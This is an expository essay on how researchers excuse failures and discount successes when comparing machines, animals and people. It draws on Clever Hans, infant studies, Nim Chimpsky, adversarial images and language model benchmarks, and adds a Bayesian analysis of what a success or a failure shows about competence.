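# Excusing Failures and Crediting Successes When Machines Are Compared with People

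## What competence and performance mean, and how scoring becomes uneven

Competence and performance are terms from linguistics and psychology. Competence is the underlying capacity to meet a task's standard of success under suitable conditions, and performance is what a person, an animal or a program does on a particular test. Some people pass a test without having the ability in question, and others fail despite having it. Researchers who compare machines with people rely on this distinction whenever they decide what a score shows, but they do not always apply it evenly. One researcher takes a machine's successes at face value and finds reasons to set its failures aside, while another accepts the failures and finds reasons to discount the successes.

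Most of the machines under discussion today are language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The prompt is the text that a user or experimenter gives the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and the result is usually a single number, the share of items the model got right. During a test, extra software often writes the model's prompts, keeps track of earlier steps and lets the model use tools. Engineers call this software the harness (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*).

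### One record, two readings

People can interpret the results of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as evidence for or against its competence. In an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, which van Duijn and colleagues recount, the model had to decode messages written in a simple code. The decoding steps are the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the message was a sentence likely to appear in ordinary text and 13% of the time when it was an improbable sentence.

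An enthusiast would cite GPT-4's 51% on likely messages and argue that nobody gets a whole hidden sentence right by luck half the time. On this view GPT-4 can decode, and something else, perhaps a preference for familiar wording, spoils the answer when the message is odd. A sceptic would cite the 13% on unlikely messages and argue that a system that could decode would do so whatever the message said, so GPT-4 must be piecing together plausible sentences from a few clues. Both explanations have a weak spot. A system that only guessed likely sentences should score close to zero on unlikely ones, not 13%. The enthusiast, meanwhile, has to explain why a mere preference for familiar wording would eliminate about three quarters of the right answers.

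People show a mild form of the same effect, since readers overlook typing errors in predictable sentences. Van Duijn and colleagues grant this but consider the gap much too large for a system with a robust grasp of the task. Later "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do far better, although the probability of the message still affects their accuracy. This doesn't settle the dispute about GPT-4, because the newer models had additional training and may have acquired something that GPT-4 lacked.

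### From grammar to machines

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, what speakers know of their language, and performance, what they manage to say and follow, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains it with everyday examples. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of *swim*. Listeners easily understand "The dog who bit the cat barked", but lose track of "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". They know the grammar of the longer sentence, but it exceeds their working memory. Both are performance errors, failures caused by something other than a lack of the competence being tested. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin because they don't know the language does lack the competence, so quiet, more time or scrap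 paper wouldn't help.

In these examples competence is a kind of knowledge, which makes the term hard to apply to machines, because people disagree about whether programs know anything. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) therefore offer a second definition that doesn't require humanlike knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A pocket calculator is competent at addition in this sense, whether or not it knows anything.

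If "ideal conditions" can include any help at all, every failure can be excused, because some further hint would always have produced the right answer, even if only by containing it. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for conditions outside the tested competence that affect the result. They count a task demand as an auxiliary factor only if it actually lowers the score and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. In a mathematics exam, handwriting that the examiner cannot read meets both requirements, but shaky multiplication does not, because it is part of the ability being tested. Some cases will fall in between, and Firestone concedes that theorists still dispute the exact status of the distinction between competence and performance. The case for the distinction rests on how useful it has been in research on infants and animals.

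### Four combinations

A system can succeed or fail whether or not it has the competence. Most of the examples below come from Millière and Rathkopf; the Mandarin one is Firestone's.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence present** | *Person:* a student who knows the subject passes the exam. *Machine:* a network that has learned a general method of addition gets a new sum right. | *Person:* a student who knows the subject fails from nerves. *Machine:* a model picks the wrong word after a few computing steps and the right one after more. |
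| **Competence absent** | *Person:* a student passes by cheating. *Machine:* a program with a giant table of stored sums gets one of the stored sums right. | *Person:* an English speaker cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin. *Machine:* the program with the table meets a sum that is not in it. |

The model that needs more steps exists. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental system that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. One test sentence describes someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, and had to get larger jars because one of the two was too big. The same model, given the same question, favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. A single sentence with two candidate answers proves little, but the model's scores on whole reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number of rounds.

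For Millière and Rathkopf, the network differs from the stored table because its addition method also works on new sums. They do not require it to add as people do.

The enthusiast overlooks success without competence. The cheat and the stored table earn the same marks as an honest student and a general method, so the score gives no reason to look further. The sceptic overlooks failure despite competence. The nervous student and the model cut short after a few steps look the same as systems that lack the competence. Explaining a wrong answer as a performance error excuses a failure, and explaining a right answer by something other than the tested competence discounts a success. Either explanation can be correct. But an enthusiast who excuses every failure has decided before the test that competence is present, and a sceptic who discounts every success has decided that it is absent, so no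 score could change either person's mind.

Both kinds of misleading result can occur in the same models. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a NeurIPS 2025 lecture, Melanie Mitchell describes how her group tested three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on simple grid puzzles. The models had to infer a rule from a few examples, apply it to a new grid, and state it in words. When they produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Accuracy alone therefore overstates how often models and people found the intended rule, though less so for people. When the puzzles were presented as pictures, the models sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid because they had misjudged something like its dimensions, and accuracy alone would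 count those answers simply as failures.

### What psychologists learned from a horse, infants and a chimpanzee

Psychologists encountered both errors long before anyone tested a language model. The best-known case of success without the claimed competence is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, read, and name musical notes, tapping out its answers with a hoof. Mitchell relates that Hans could perform even when his trainer was away, which counted against the obvious suspicion of fraud, and that an official inquiry in 1904 pronounced the abilities genuine.

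The psychologist Oskar Pfungst settled the matter by 1907. As he describes in *Clever Hans*, he asked the horse questions whose answers nobody present knew. When he held up number cards that only the horse could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. To test addition, the horse's owner, Mr. von Osten, whispered one number into its ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have worked out the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when both men knew the sum.

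Pfungst was just as careful to ensure that Hans's failures were fair to the horse. He alternated trials with questioners who knew the answer and questioners who did not, so that fatigue or unfamiliar conditions could not explain the wrong answers. When he fitted Hans with large blinders, the horse strained to see round them and often succeeded. Hans wore the blinders in all of these trials, so their discomfort could not explain why he answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner but in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not.

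The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could make Hans fail by holding the movement back, and could get any answer he liked by making it on purpose. These results are better evidence than the wrong answers alone, because they show what had produced the right ones.

Von Osten excused Hans's failures because he believed that Hans heard the questioner's inner speech and went wrong when something blocked the sound. His trials seemed to support this. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when the sound was supposedly blocked and none of 28 wrong when it was not. Pfungst repeated both kinds of trial and still got some correct answers when the sound was supposedly blocked. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Von Osten expected Hans to fail in the blocked trials, and his own head movements presumably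 caused the wrong answers.

The episode pushed animal researchers towards apparatus that limits contact between experimenter and subject, according to *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*. But more than a century after Hans became famous, Beran (2012) complained in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many animal studies were still passing peer review without proper controls for cueing.

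Infants, by contrast, may know more than their behaviour shows. Babies let go of their favourite toys with no sign of concern about where they will land. In an adult that would look like ignorance of gravity, but in a baby it may only reflect poor control of the hands. Psychologists therefore measured how long infants look at things, which requires no fine movement. In an experiment by Needham and Baillargeon (1993), which Firestone describes, infants watched puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing under it. They stared measurably longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Firestone concludes that they "knew about gravity all along". That is strong wording for a difference in looking time, but the result does make dropped toys poor evidence of ignorance.

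Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not understand that an object out of sight still exists. Mitchell reports a similar reply from many later psychologists, who think such infants may forget the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to search for it.

A gentler test can produce the opposite error, because infants too can give the expected response for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a seventeen-year dispute over one such case. In 2007 a team reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it back down, and concluded that infants prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, infants preferred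 the hinderer, and when they put it in both, infants showed no preference. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that small differences in the new scenes might have kept infants from recognising what the climber was trying to do, which would make the failed replication a performance error. Then in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Each side had proposed a specific cause that others could test, which is more than most disputes over benchmark scores produce.

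Sometimes a failure persists after researchers remove the suspected obstacle. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak English, perhaps because their vocal tracts cannot form the sounds. In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace and his colleagues avoided this problem by teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary remained far smaller than that of children with comparable experience. He also never acquired syntax, the rules by which signers embed and modify phrases to build new sentences. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

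The conclusion that the chimpanzee Nim lacked competence in language is safer, though still not certain. About sixty people looked after him during the project, few of them proficient signers, and he had many of his lessons in a noisy, windowless room that frightened him, so a determined defender could blame his failure on the teaching. But the signing itself counts against that explanation. Terrace had believed that Nim was learning language, and changed his mind when he went through the videotapes and saw that Nim was largely copying his teachers to get rewards. Nim's longest utterance was sixteen signs long, nearly all of them repetitions of *give*, *orange*, *eat* and *me*.

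Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it equalises or accommodates the different constraints on the systems compared. He derives three principles for such comparisons from experiments on machine vision, and offers a machine counterpart to Nim. In 2018 Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple drawings of shapes. The networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but all nine stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. For one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million.

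The usual excuses do not apply to this failure. People and networks had the same two possible answers, blurry human eyesight could hardly explain why the people did better, and the task was not unique to humans, since ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar ones. Firestone still allows that some other test might reveal the ability. The verdict also applies only to networks of that design, trained in that way, and not to later systems.

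## Arguments for and against treating successes and failures differently

### Comparing machines with an idealised person

The networks that could not tell same from different did badly against real people, whose results the experimenters could check. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics of machines often compare neural networks with an imaginary person who learns a new concept from one example, never misreads a picture and always knows the reasons for a decision. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means defining an ability by its human form and then exaggerating how good people are at it.

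Some experimenters made the same mistake with apes. They tested children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, then compared the scores. Anyone who believes that human ability doesn't depend on such comforts will see no reason to give both groups the same ones.

Buckner rebuts four common criticisms of deep neural networks, which pass information through many layers of simple processing units. One criticism is that these networks need far too much data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played more than 100 million games in training, whereas Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that critics undercount human experience. He would count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than one, because human vision takes in ten to twelve images a second and the brain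 replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming.

That estimate depends heavily on the replay, since ten minutes at his rate comes to about 7,000 images at most. He concedes that it is hard to decide which features of human learning to count. He also leaves out language, where the gap is harder to close. Kodner, Payne and Heinz point out in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that children become fluent on several orders of magnitude less data than language models need. Millière (2024) puts the gap at four to five orders of magnitude for GPT-3 and GPT-4 in *Language Models as Models of Language*. A child's brain would have to replay every sentence at least ten thousand times to make up the difference. Still, slow learning is weak evidence about what a system can do once it has learned.

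Critics also argue that networks never learned the categories at all, because some pictures fool networks but not people. In a well-known example, a pattern of noise too faint for people to notice changed a network's answer from "panda", with 58% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99% confidence. Networks also confidently label some images that look meaningless to people.

Buckner cites an experiment by Zhou and Firestone (2019) on the meaningless images. People who had to choose from a list of labels, as the network did, predicted the network's choices with high accuracy. A person can ordinarily reject such an image as nonsense, but the network could not. Buckner also cites Ilyas and colleagues on altered photographs. They trained networks only on altered pictures and found that the networks then classified new, ordinary ones well. When they removed the features that made networks easy to fool,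 accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. The networks had therefore picked up real regularities that people do not use. This is a good answer to the claim that the networks learned nothing about the categories, but a network that labels an altered photograph "gibbon" is still wrong if the aim is to identify the animal in the picture.

### Do researchers use the distinction in only one direction?

Millière and Rathkopf make a similar complaint about tests of language models. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability. (They also describe a second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is the refusal to credit a model whose method differs from the human one.)

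Their examples from people and animals show that a failure can be misleading for many reasons. An animal that sees a mark on its body in a mirror may ignore it because it doesn't care about removing it. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude. A student may fail to solve a problem mentally but solve it at once with pen and paper.

For language models, they list three kinds of auxiliary factor. The test may demand something extra, such as answering a question about grammar when the ability being studied is only sensitivity to grammar. The model may have too little computation before it must answer. Or one process inside the model may interfere with another. For instance, small networks that learn clock arithmetic can develop a general method while the answers they memorised earlier still lower their scores on new sums.

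Millière and Rathkopf claim that psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance both to excuse people's failures and to discount their successes, while researchers who study language models use it "almost exclusively" to discount successes. They offer no count or survey to support this claim about frequency. A footnote cites one post by the linguist Emily Bender, but only to illustrate the motive they suspect, a reasonable wish to restrain anthropomorphism.

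Their own article discusses several counterexamples, in which Hu and Frank, Lampinen, and Webb and colleagues all excused failures by language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also quotes a different complaint from Harding and Sharadin (2024), who think that evaluators frequently ignore the distinction altogether, taking good scores as proof of competence and bad scores as proof of its absence. That would be carelessness about both successes and failures rather than prejudice against machines. Harding and Sharadin's "frequently" is an impression too, so we don't know how common either habit is.

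### The sceptics' case for unequal treatment

Sceptics can accept that models sometimes fail for irrelevant reasons and still argue that their successes need more scrutiny than their failures. One reason is that fluent writing impresses people. By 2023, text from language models was often indistinguishable from human writing, according to *Language Is More Than Text* (2023). In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) explain that this fluency can mislead because formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) is distinct from functional competence (understanding and using language in the world). The human brain relies on different mechanisms for the two, and the models of that time were surprisingly good at the first but "spotty" at the second.

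Someone who has only met fluent speakers who understood what they were saying will easily infer understanding from fluency. The assessment of functional competence is out of date because developers have since trained reasoning models that do much better on difficult problems. But well-written prose is still weak evidence that its reasoning is sound.

The way language models are trained gives sceptics another reason to doubt their successes. When a person describes grief convincingly, we usually assume that they have felt it. A language model has learned from a great many descriptions of grief, and could produce another one without feeling anything. Linguists who have tested chatbots on grammar warn more generally that success at a task need not imply in a model what it implies in a person. The warning also applies to failures, because a model that fails at one task may still succeed at others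 that people find similar.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) accept that a model's history can weaken the case for crediting it with an ability, but only if explaining its success by that history competes with explaining it by the ability. "It is just predicting the next word" often does not compete with "it is doing arithmetic", because a system might predict what follows "2 + 2 =" by doing the sum. Likewise, most people do not think that explaining human behaviour by neurons rules out explaining it by reasons. This objection works against sceptics who treat training on text as proof of imitation, but it is compatible with the more cautious view that such training makes a model more likely than a person to succeed without the competence.

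The most serious worry is that a claim of competence becomes untestable if its defenders can blame every failure on the prompt, the answer format or the time limit. Clever Hans's owner also made an excuse, but he proposed a way to test it.

Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that reasons for discounting a success can be untestable too. His example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published a book of poems in 1773. Boston printers did not believe that she had written them, so eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the poems as imitation, and Gilestro asks what further evidence could have changed his mind. He stresses that the moral situations are not comparable, only the form of the argument. He argues that critics who call everything a language model does "mere mimicry" have likewise left themselves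 no way to find out that they are wrong.

He adds that nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books. This is a good reply to people who object to training itself. But examiners do discount a student's answer if the student saw that exact question the night before, and many sceptics make the same objection to models' answers.

### How much a success or a failure should count

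A short calculation shows when it is correct to treat successes and failures differently. It uses two probabilities for each test item. The slip rate, *s*, is the chance that a system with the competence fails the item. The guess rate, *g*, is the chance that a system without the competence passes it through luck, memory or a shortcut.

Suppose someone starts with some odds that a model is competent, meaning the probability that it is competent divided by the probability that it is not. By Bayes's rule, a new result multiplies those odds by the probability of the result if the model is competent, divided by its probability if the model is not. If a competent model passes with probability 1 − *s* and a model without the competence passes with probability *g*, a success multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*)/*g* and a failure multiplies them by *s*/(1 − *g*).

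The table covers three kinds of item, with rates invented for illustration. The last two columns start from a 50% chance that the model is competent.

| Item | *s* | *g* | Success multiplies odds by | Failure multiplies odds by | Chance of competence after success | Chance of competence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary four-choice question | 0.1 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.13 | 78% | 12% |
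| Hard open problem | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | about 0.5 | 98% | 34% |
| Leaked question | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

A failure on the ordinary question is stronger evidence than a success. A failure divides the odds that the system has the competence by 7.5, while a success only multiplies them by 3.6, because lucky guesses are common and slips are rare. On the hard problem, success is very strong evidence and failure is fairly weak evidence, because hardly anyone solves it without the competence and half of those who have it fail anyway. On the leaked question, a system that memorised the answer does as well as one that could work it out, so neither result is evidence about competence.

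Suppose competent systems fail an item at rate *s* and other systems pass it at rate *g*. As long as competent systems pass more often than others, success is stronger evidence than failure when *s* is larger than *g*, and weaker evidence when *s* is smaller. An enthusiast who gives a model great credit for solving one hard problem, and discounts its failure on another, may therefore be reasoning well. So may a sceptic who discounts a correct multiple-choice answer but takes a wrong one seriously.

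The error is choosing *s* or *g* after seeing the result. Suppose an enthusiast sees a model fail the four-choice question and only then decides that competent models slip on such questions three times in four. With *s* at 0.75, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.75, or 1, which leaves them unchanged. But a success would now multiply them by 0.25/0.25, which is also 1. On any item, a failure has no effect only when *s* equals 1 − *g*, and then a success has no effect either. Anyone who completely excuses the failure must therefore give up credit for successes on items of the same kind.

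Sceptics face the same problem. A sceptic who explains away a success by raising *g* to 0.9 is treating the question like the leaked question in the table, and can no longer cite failures on it as evidence that the model lacks the competence. People can avoid these consequences only by using one pair of rates for successes and another for failures.

This arithmetic is harder to apply to real tests. A four-choice question has a guess rate of 0.25 only if a system without the competence picks at random, and a system that uses a shortcut instead may pass far more often. The rates can also differ between a person and a model on the same item, as the sceptics' argument about training implies. Results on several items can be multiplied together only if the items are independent. Three independent failures on ordinary four-choice questions would divide the odds by about 420, but if the same confusing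 answer format caused all three, they would be little more informative than one failure.

### From fragile performance to missing competence

Sceptics usually show that a model passes a test but fails slightly altered versions of it, and seldom rely on a single wrong answer. Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "robustness strategy" for inferring from this kind of fragility that the model lacks the ability being tested. They compare this reasoning to that of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but scores at chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or memorised questions the tutor had used before.

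Their version of the argument has three steps. First, if a model has some capability, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that capability is enough. Second, the model fails a task of that type. Third, we should therefore be less confident that it has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such reasoning can be informative, but raise several objections to how people use it. One is that a failure may have a better explanation than missing competence. For example, language models have had trouble counting the *r*'s in "strawberry". Before a model processes a word, software splits it into chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They liken this to a problem of perception rather than of thought.

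They also point out that people make predictable mistakes and are still credited with the ability. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, yet psychologists do not conclude that people cannot judge such probabilities. Many people also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, overlooking that the story is about Noah.

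Language models make a similar-looking mistake. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models still gave that answer when the mother was the parent who died, or when the story emphasised that the surgeon was a man. One commentator took this as proof of "pure regurgitation". Grzankowski and colleagues think that, as with Moses, the question triggered a familiar answer too quickly.

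Their other objections concern what the tests measure. If a new question differs from a published one only in the names of the characters, a model may still be relying on memory. The sceptic needs to say how different the question must be, without setting a standard that also disqualifies people, who depend heavily on practice and wording. It is also unclear which features belong to an ability. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If a theorist includes that discomfort in the definition of belief, no system that lacks it can have beliefs. A very loose definition would attribute beliefs even to a chess computer.

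Sceptics can fairly reply to some of this that the robustness strategy requires only less confidence that a system has the competence, not certainty that it lacks it. As the calculation shows, a failure should reduce that confidence unless a competent system would have been just as likely to fail as an incompetent one. Excusing a failure therefore depends on how often people fail on the same items, not just on whether they sometimes fail. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people may be less vulnerable to the altered surgeon riddle than models are.

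The excuse for the surgeon riddle also casts doubt on the model's success with the original version. If a model answers the altered riddle by jumping to a familiar answer, it probably answered the original the same way, so its success there no longer shows that it can reason about families. By contrast, the excuse for "strawberry", that the model lacks access to letters, explains why it miscounts them but gives no reason to doubt its successes at counting other things.

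The robustness strategy is weak at its first step, which sets a standard no person could meet. A sceptic can repair it by saying that a competent system should *usually* cope with small changes. A single failure is then only weak evidence of incompetence, and the sceptic has to show a pattern of failures that competent systems rarely have.

### Does the distinction apply to language models at all?

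Some linguists think the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to language models, because the models have no gap between the two. People who lose track of a long nested sentence often work it out when they have time to reread it, which suggests that the fault was in their memory, not their grammar. On this view, a language model has no separate knowledge that a memory limit could hide. If it analyses such a sentence wrongly, its competence is at fault, and more time will not help. Proponents pointed out in 2023 that ChatGPT got a nested sentence wrong and did no better when told to think a bit longer.

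Millière and Rathkopf reply that more time does help in some cases. The same model can fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it after writing out more intermediate steps. Even before reasoning models appeared, instructing models to think step by step had substantially improved their scores. The trial with ChatGPT was a weak test, since telling a model to take longer gives it no extra computation unless it writes more before it answers. So the claim that extra time and resources never help a language model is false, though it may hold for particular failures.

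It is less clear whether this amounts to the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. Millière thinks a poor choice of test format is not quite like a human slip of the tongue. He sees a closer parallel when several mechanisms in a model compete to determine its answer and one of them could do the task. Hu and Levy, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), propose to equate competence with the information in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and performance with its answers to prompts. Other linguists dispute that proposal. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) looks for competence in the model's internal activity instead, and reports that training models to follow instructions improved their answers but left that measure of competence largely unchanged. According to *Competence-Based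 Analysis of Language Models* (2023), researchers had no generally accepted framework for studying competence in these models. Writers therefore need to define the two terms whenever they use them.

Another argument is that a model's success may reveal little about people. Dupre (2021), in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, observes that networks learn from linguistic performance, the sentences people produce, while linguistic theories aim to describe competence, the grammar in people's heads. Researchers have usually assumed that performance is competence plus some noise. If the gap is large and systematic, linguists might learn little about competence even from a network that closely matches human sentences.

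Millière answers that this argument holds only if the gap is large, and many linguists outside Chomsky's tradition do not believe it is. Part of the case for a large gap was that children could not learn grammar from examples alone, and models that do learn grammar from examples weaken that case. Dupre allows that a model could in principle acquire humanlike rules from performance data, though he would find it surprising.

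Moro, Greco and Cappa make a related argument in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains* (2023). They believe that certain principles are built into the human language faculty, and they call languages that break these principles "impossible". Such a language might base its rules on a word's position in the sentence rather than its grammatical role. Moro, Greco and Cappa claim that language models have no equivalent limit and are therefore unsuitable as models of the human faculty. Mitchell and Bowers (2020) had earlier found that an older type of network learned to match subjects and verbs even in languages with reversed or shuffled word order, which supports this claim.

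Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by training versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on English and on scrambled forms of it. Millière reports that the models predicted words best in ordinary English and worst in randomly shuffled sentences. The result for random shuffles is weak evidence, because those sentences have no word order for any learner to discover. The models also did worse when sentences were shuffled by a fixed rule, which is better evidence of a preference for natural languages, though not of an inability to learn the others.

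Even if the conclusions of Dupre and of Moro, Greco and Cappa are right, they concern models as theories of the human mind. A system can be able to meet a standard of grammatical correctness without having acquired that ability, or exercising it, as people do. Linguists divide along this line. Ramchand (2025) denies that language models are a rival to linguistic theory, but urges her colleagues to work out how competence connects with performance. Chesi (2025) thinks that trained models express something very similar to an adult's competence. He compares a network's architecture before training with the innate equipment that allows a child to learn a language. On that comparison, one can doubt that a network learns as a child does and still credit the trained model with knowing the grammar.

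### What an acceptable excuse or discount requires

Anyone who excuses a failure or discounts a success attributes the result to some factor other than competence. Such an explanation must meet three conditions to be good rather than merely convenient. There must be evidence for the factor besides the result it is supposed to explain. The explanation must predict which items the factor affects and which it does not. Finally, removing the factor must change the result.

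Pfungst had three kinds of evidence for discounting the apparent arithmetic of the horse Clever Hans. He could see the questioner's head movements that cued Hans, he predicted when Hans would fail, and the successes largely disappeared when he removed the cue. The owner's excuse for Hans's failures also implied a prediction, but that prediction proved wrong.

Lack of computation is one of the better-supported excuses for language models' failures. Theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that the standard type of language model cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps if it has to answer immediately. This evidence does not depend on any particular test, and it predicts that answering immediately should hurt performance more on such problems than on simple factual questions. When Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) let a model write more before answering, its scores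 on difficult mathematics and science questions rose.

The excuse for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is easy to check in the same way. Anyone with access to the software can see how it splits the word. If the excuse is right, the model should have trouble with letters but not with counting whole words. A tester can also remove the obstacle by putting spaces between the letters. If the model still miscounts, this excuse does not explain the error.

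It can be acceptable to discount a machine's success because the model had seen the question before, since investigators can look for the question in the training data and write new ones of equal difficulty. The objection that the machine "only imitates" is not an acceptable reason until someone says which items imitation would get wrong. Buckner similarly warns that critics who demand "real" or "genuine" intelligence can tighten the definition each time a machine meets it.

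Removing a factor can also make a test too easy. A hint that contains half the solution will raise the scores of systems both with and without the competence, so it lowers the slip rate but raises the guess rate. Testers can check for this by giving the same hint to a system they know lacks the competence. If its score rises just as much, the original system's improvement is no evidence that it was competent all along.

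## Experiments that give people and machines the same conditions

If people and machines take a test under different conditions, the difference in their scores may come from the conditions. Researchers can check by removing the difference in conditions and testing again. Firestone describes three ways to do this: place human limits on the machine, place the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He illustrates all three with experiments on image recognition.

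### Equalising tests of vision

Adversarial images are altered pictures that fool networks but not people, like the panda that a network called a "gibbon". A network receives the exact numbers in the image file, while a person looks at a screen through eyes that blur fine detail. Firestone notes that some alterations are too small to change a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit colour display, so they never reach the viewer's eyes. This difference in input complicates the conclusion some critics drew from these images, that human and machine vision must work very differently.

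In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave neural networks a limit of human vision by passing pictures through a model of the retina first. They then looked for alterations that still fooled many networks. These alterations also influenced people's answers when people saw the pictures briefly. In one case, a cat that the networks classified as a dog had gained doglike features that people could see.

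This experiment explains why the usual alterations have no effect on people, but it does not show that those alterations would fool people who could see them. The alterations that did fool people were new and visible. People also had very little time to look, and might have corrected themselves if they had had longer. Firestone accepts that the limits of the eye may not explain every difference of this kind between people and machines.

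Zhou and Firestone did the reverse and put a machine's limit on people, in the experiment that Buckner cites in defence of neural networks. They first reported it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018). They showed 200 people 48 meaningless-looking images that a network had labelled. One of these, a pattern of black and white bars on a swirling background, had been labelled "crossword puzzle". For each image, people saw the network's label and a label taken at random from another image, and guessed which one the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images.

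Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers criticised this line of evidence in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). A random wrong label is often easy to reject, which is an obvious weakness of the design. Someone who sees black and white segments will prefer "crossword puzzle" to "bagel" even if the image looks very little like a crossword, whereas the network had to pick its label from a long list. People were also predicting the machine's answer rather than saying what they saw. The experiment is good evidence that the network's labels are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that people and networks see the images in the same way.

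Firestone's example of fitting the task to each system begins with a study in which Ullman and colleagues showed people small patches cut from photographs. People could recognise an airplane from a patch that contained its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch became slightly smaller. The accuracy of networks that saw the same patches fell only gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on discrete features and networks do not.

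However, they had found those patches by testing people. Funke and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, instead searched for patches that a network recognised at least 50% of the time, but less than 50% of the time after any further 20% crop or 20% loss of resolution. The network's accuracy dropped sharply on these patches too.

That definition guarantees some drop, because every patch is chosen for being just good enough. It does not determine the size of the drop, but it makes the original comparison unfair. People saw patches selected for a sudden drop in human accuracy, while networks saw patches that were not selected for a sudden drop in theirs. The remaining difference is that people and networks need different patches, so they must rely on different parts of the picture.

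Firestone also discusses networks that classify a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture was useless for telling objects apart, and those networks classified the cat as "cat". Firestone concludes that the networks had always been able to use shape but had never needed to. That goes too far, because the networks that succeeded were trained differently from the ones that failed. The result shows only that networks of this type can learn to rely on shape.

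### Judging whether two shapes are the same

Firestone's example of a difference between people and machines that remained under fair testing was the same/different task, in which nine networks could tell whether two shapes touched but not whether they were identical. The networks were small, with two, four or six convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*). Yet Kim and colleagues concluded that feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output, have a "fundamental inability to efficiently and robustly learn visual relations".

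By 2020, Funke and colleagues had trained a larger feedforward network, a ResNet, on 28,000 images per problem, and it got more than 90% right on every problem in the same collection, including the same/different ones. In a footnote, Firestone describes this work as an inefficient, brute-force solution. His criticism has some merit, because with fewer training images the network's accuracy fell faster on same/different problems than on spatial ones. The same/different problems therefore required more training, but the network could learn them.

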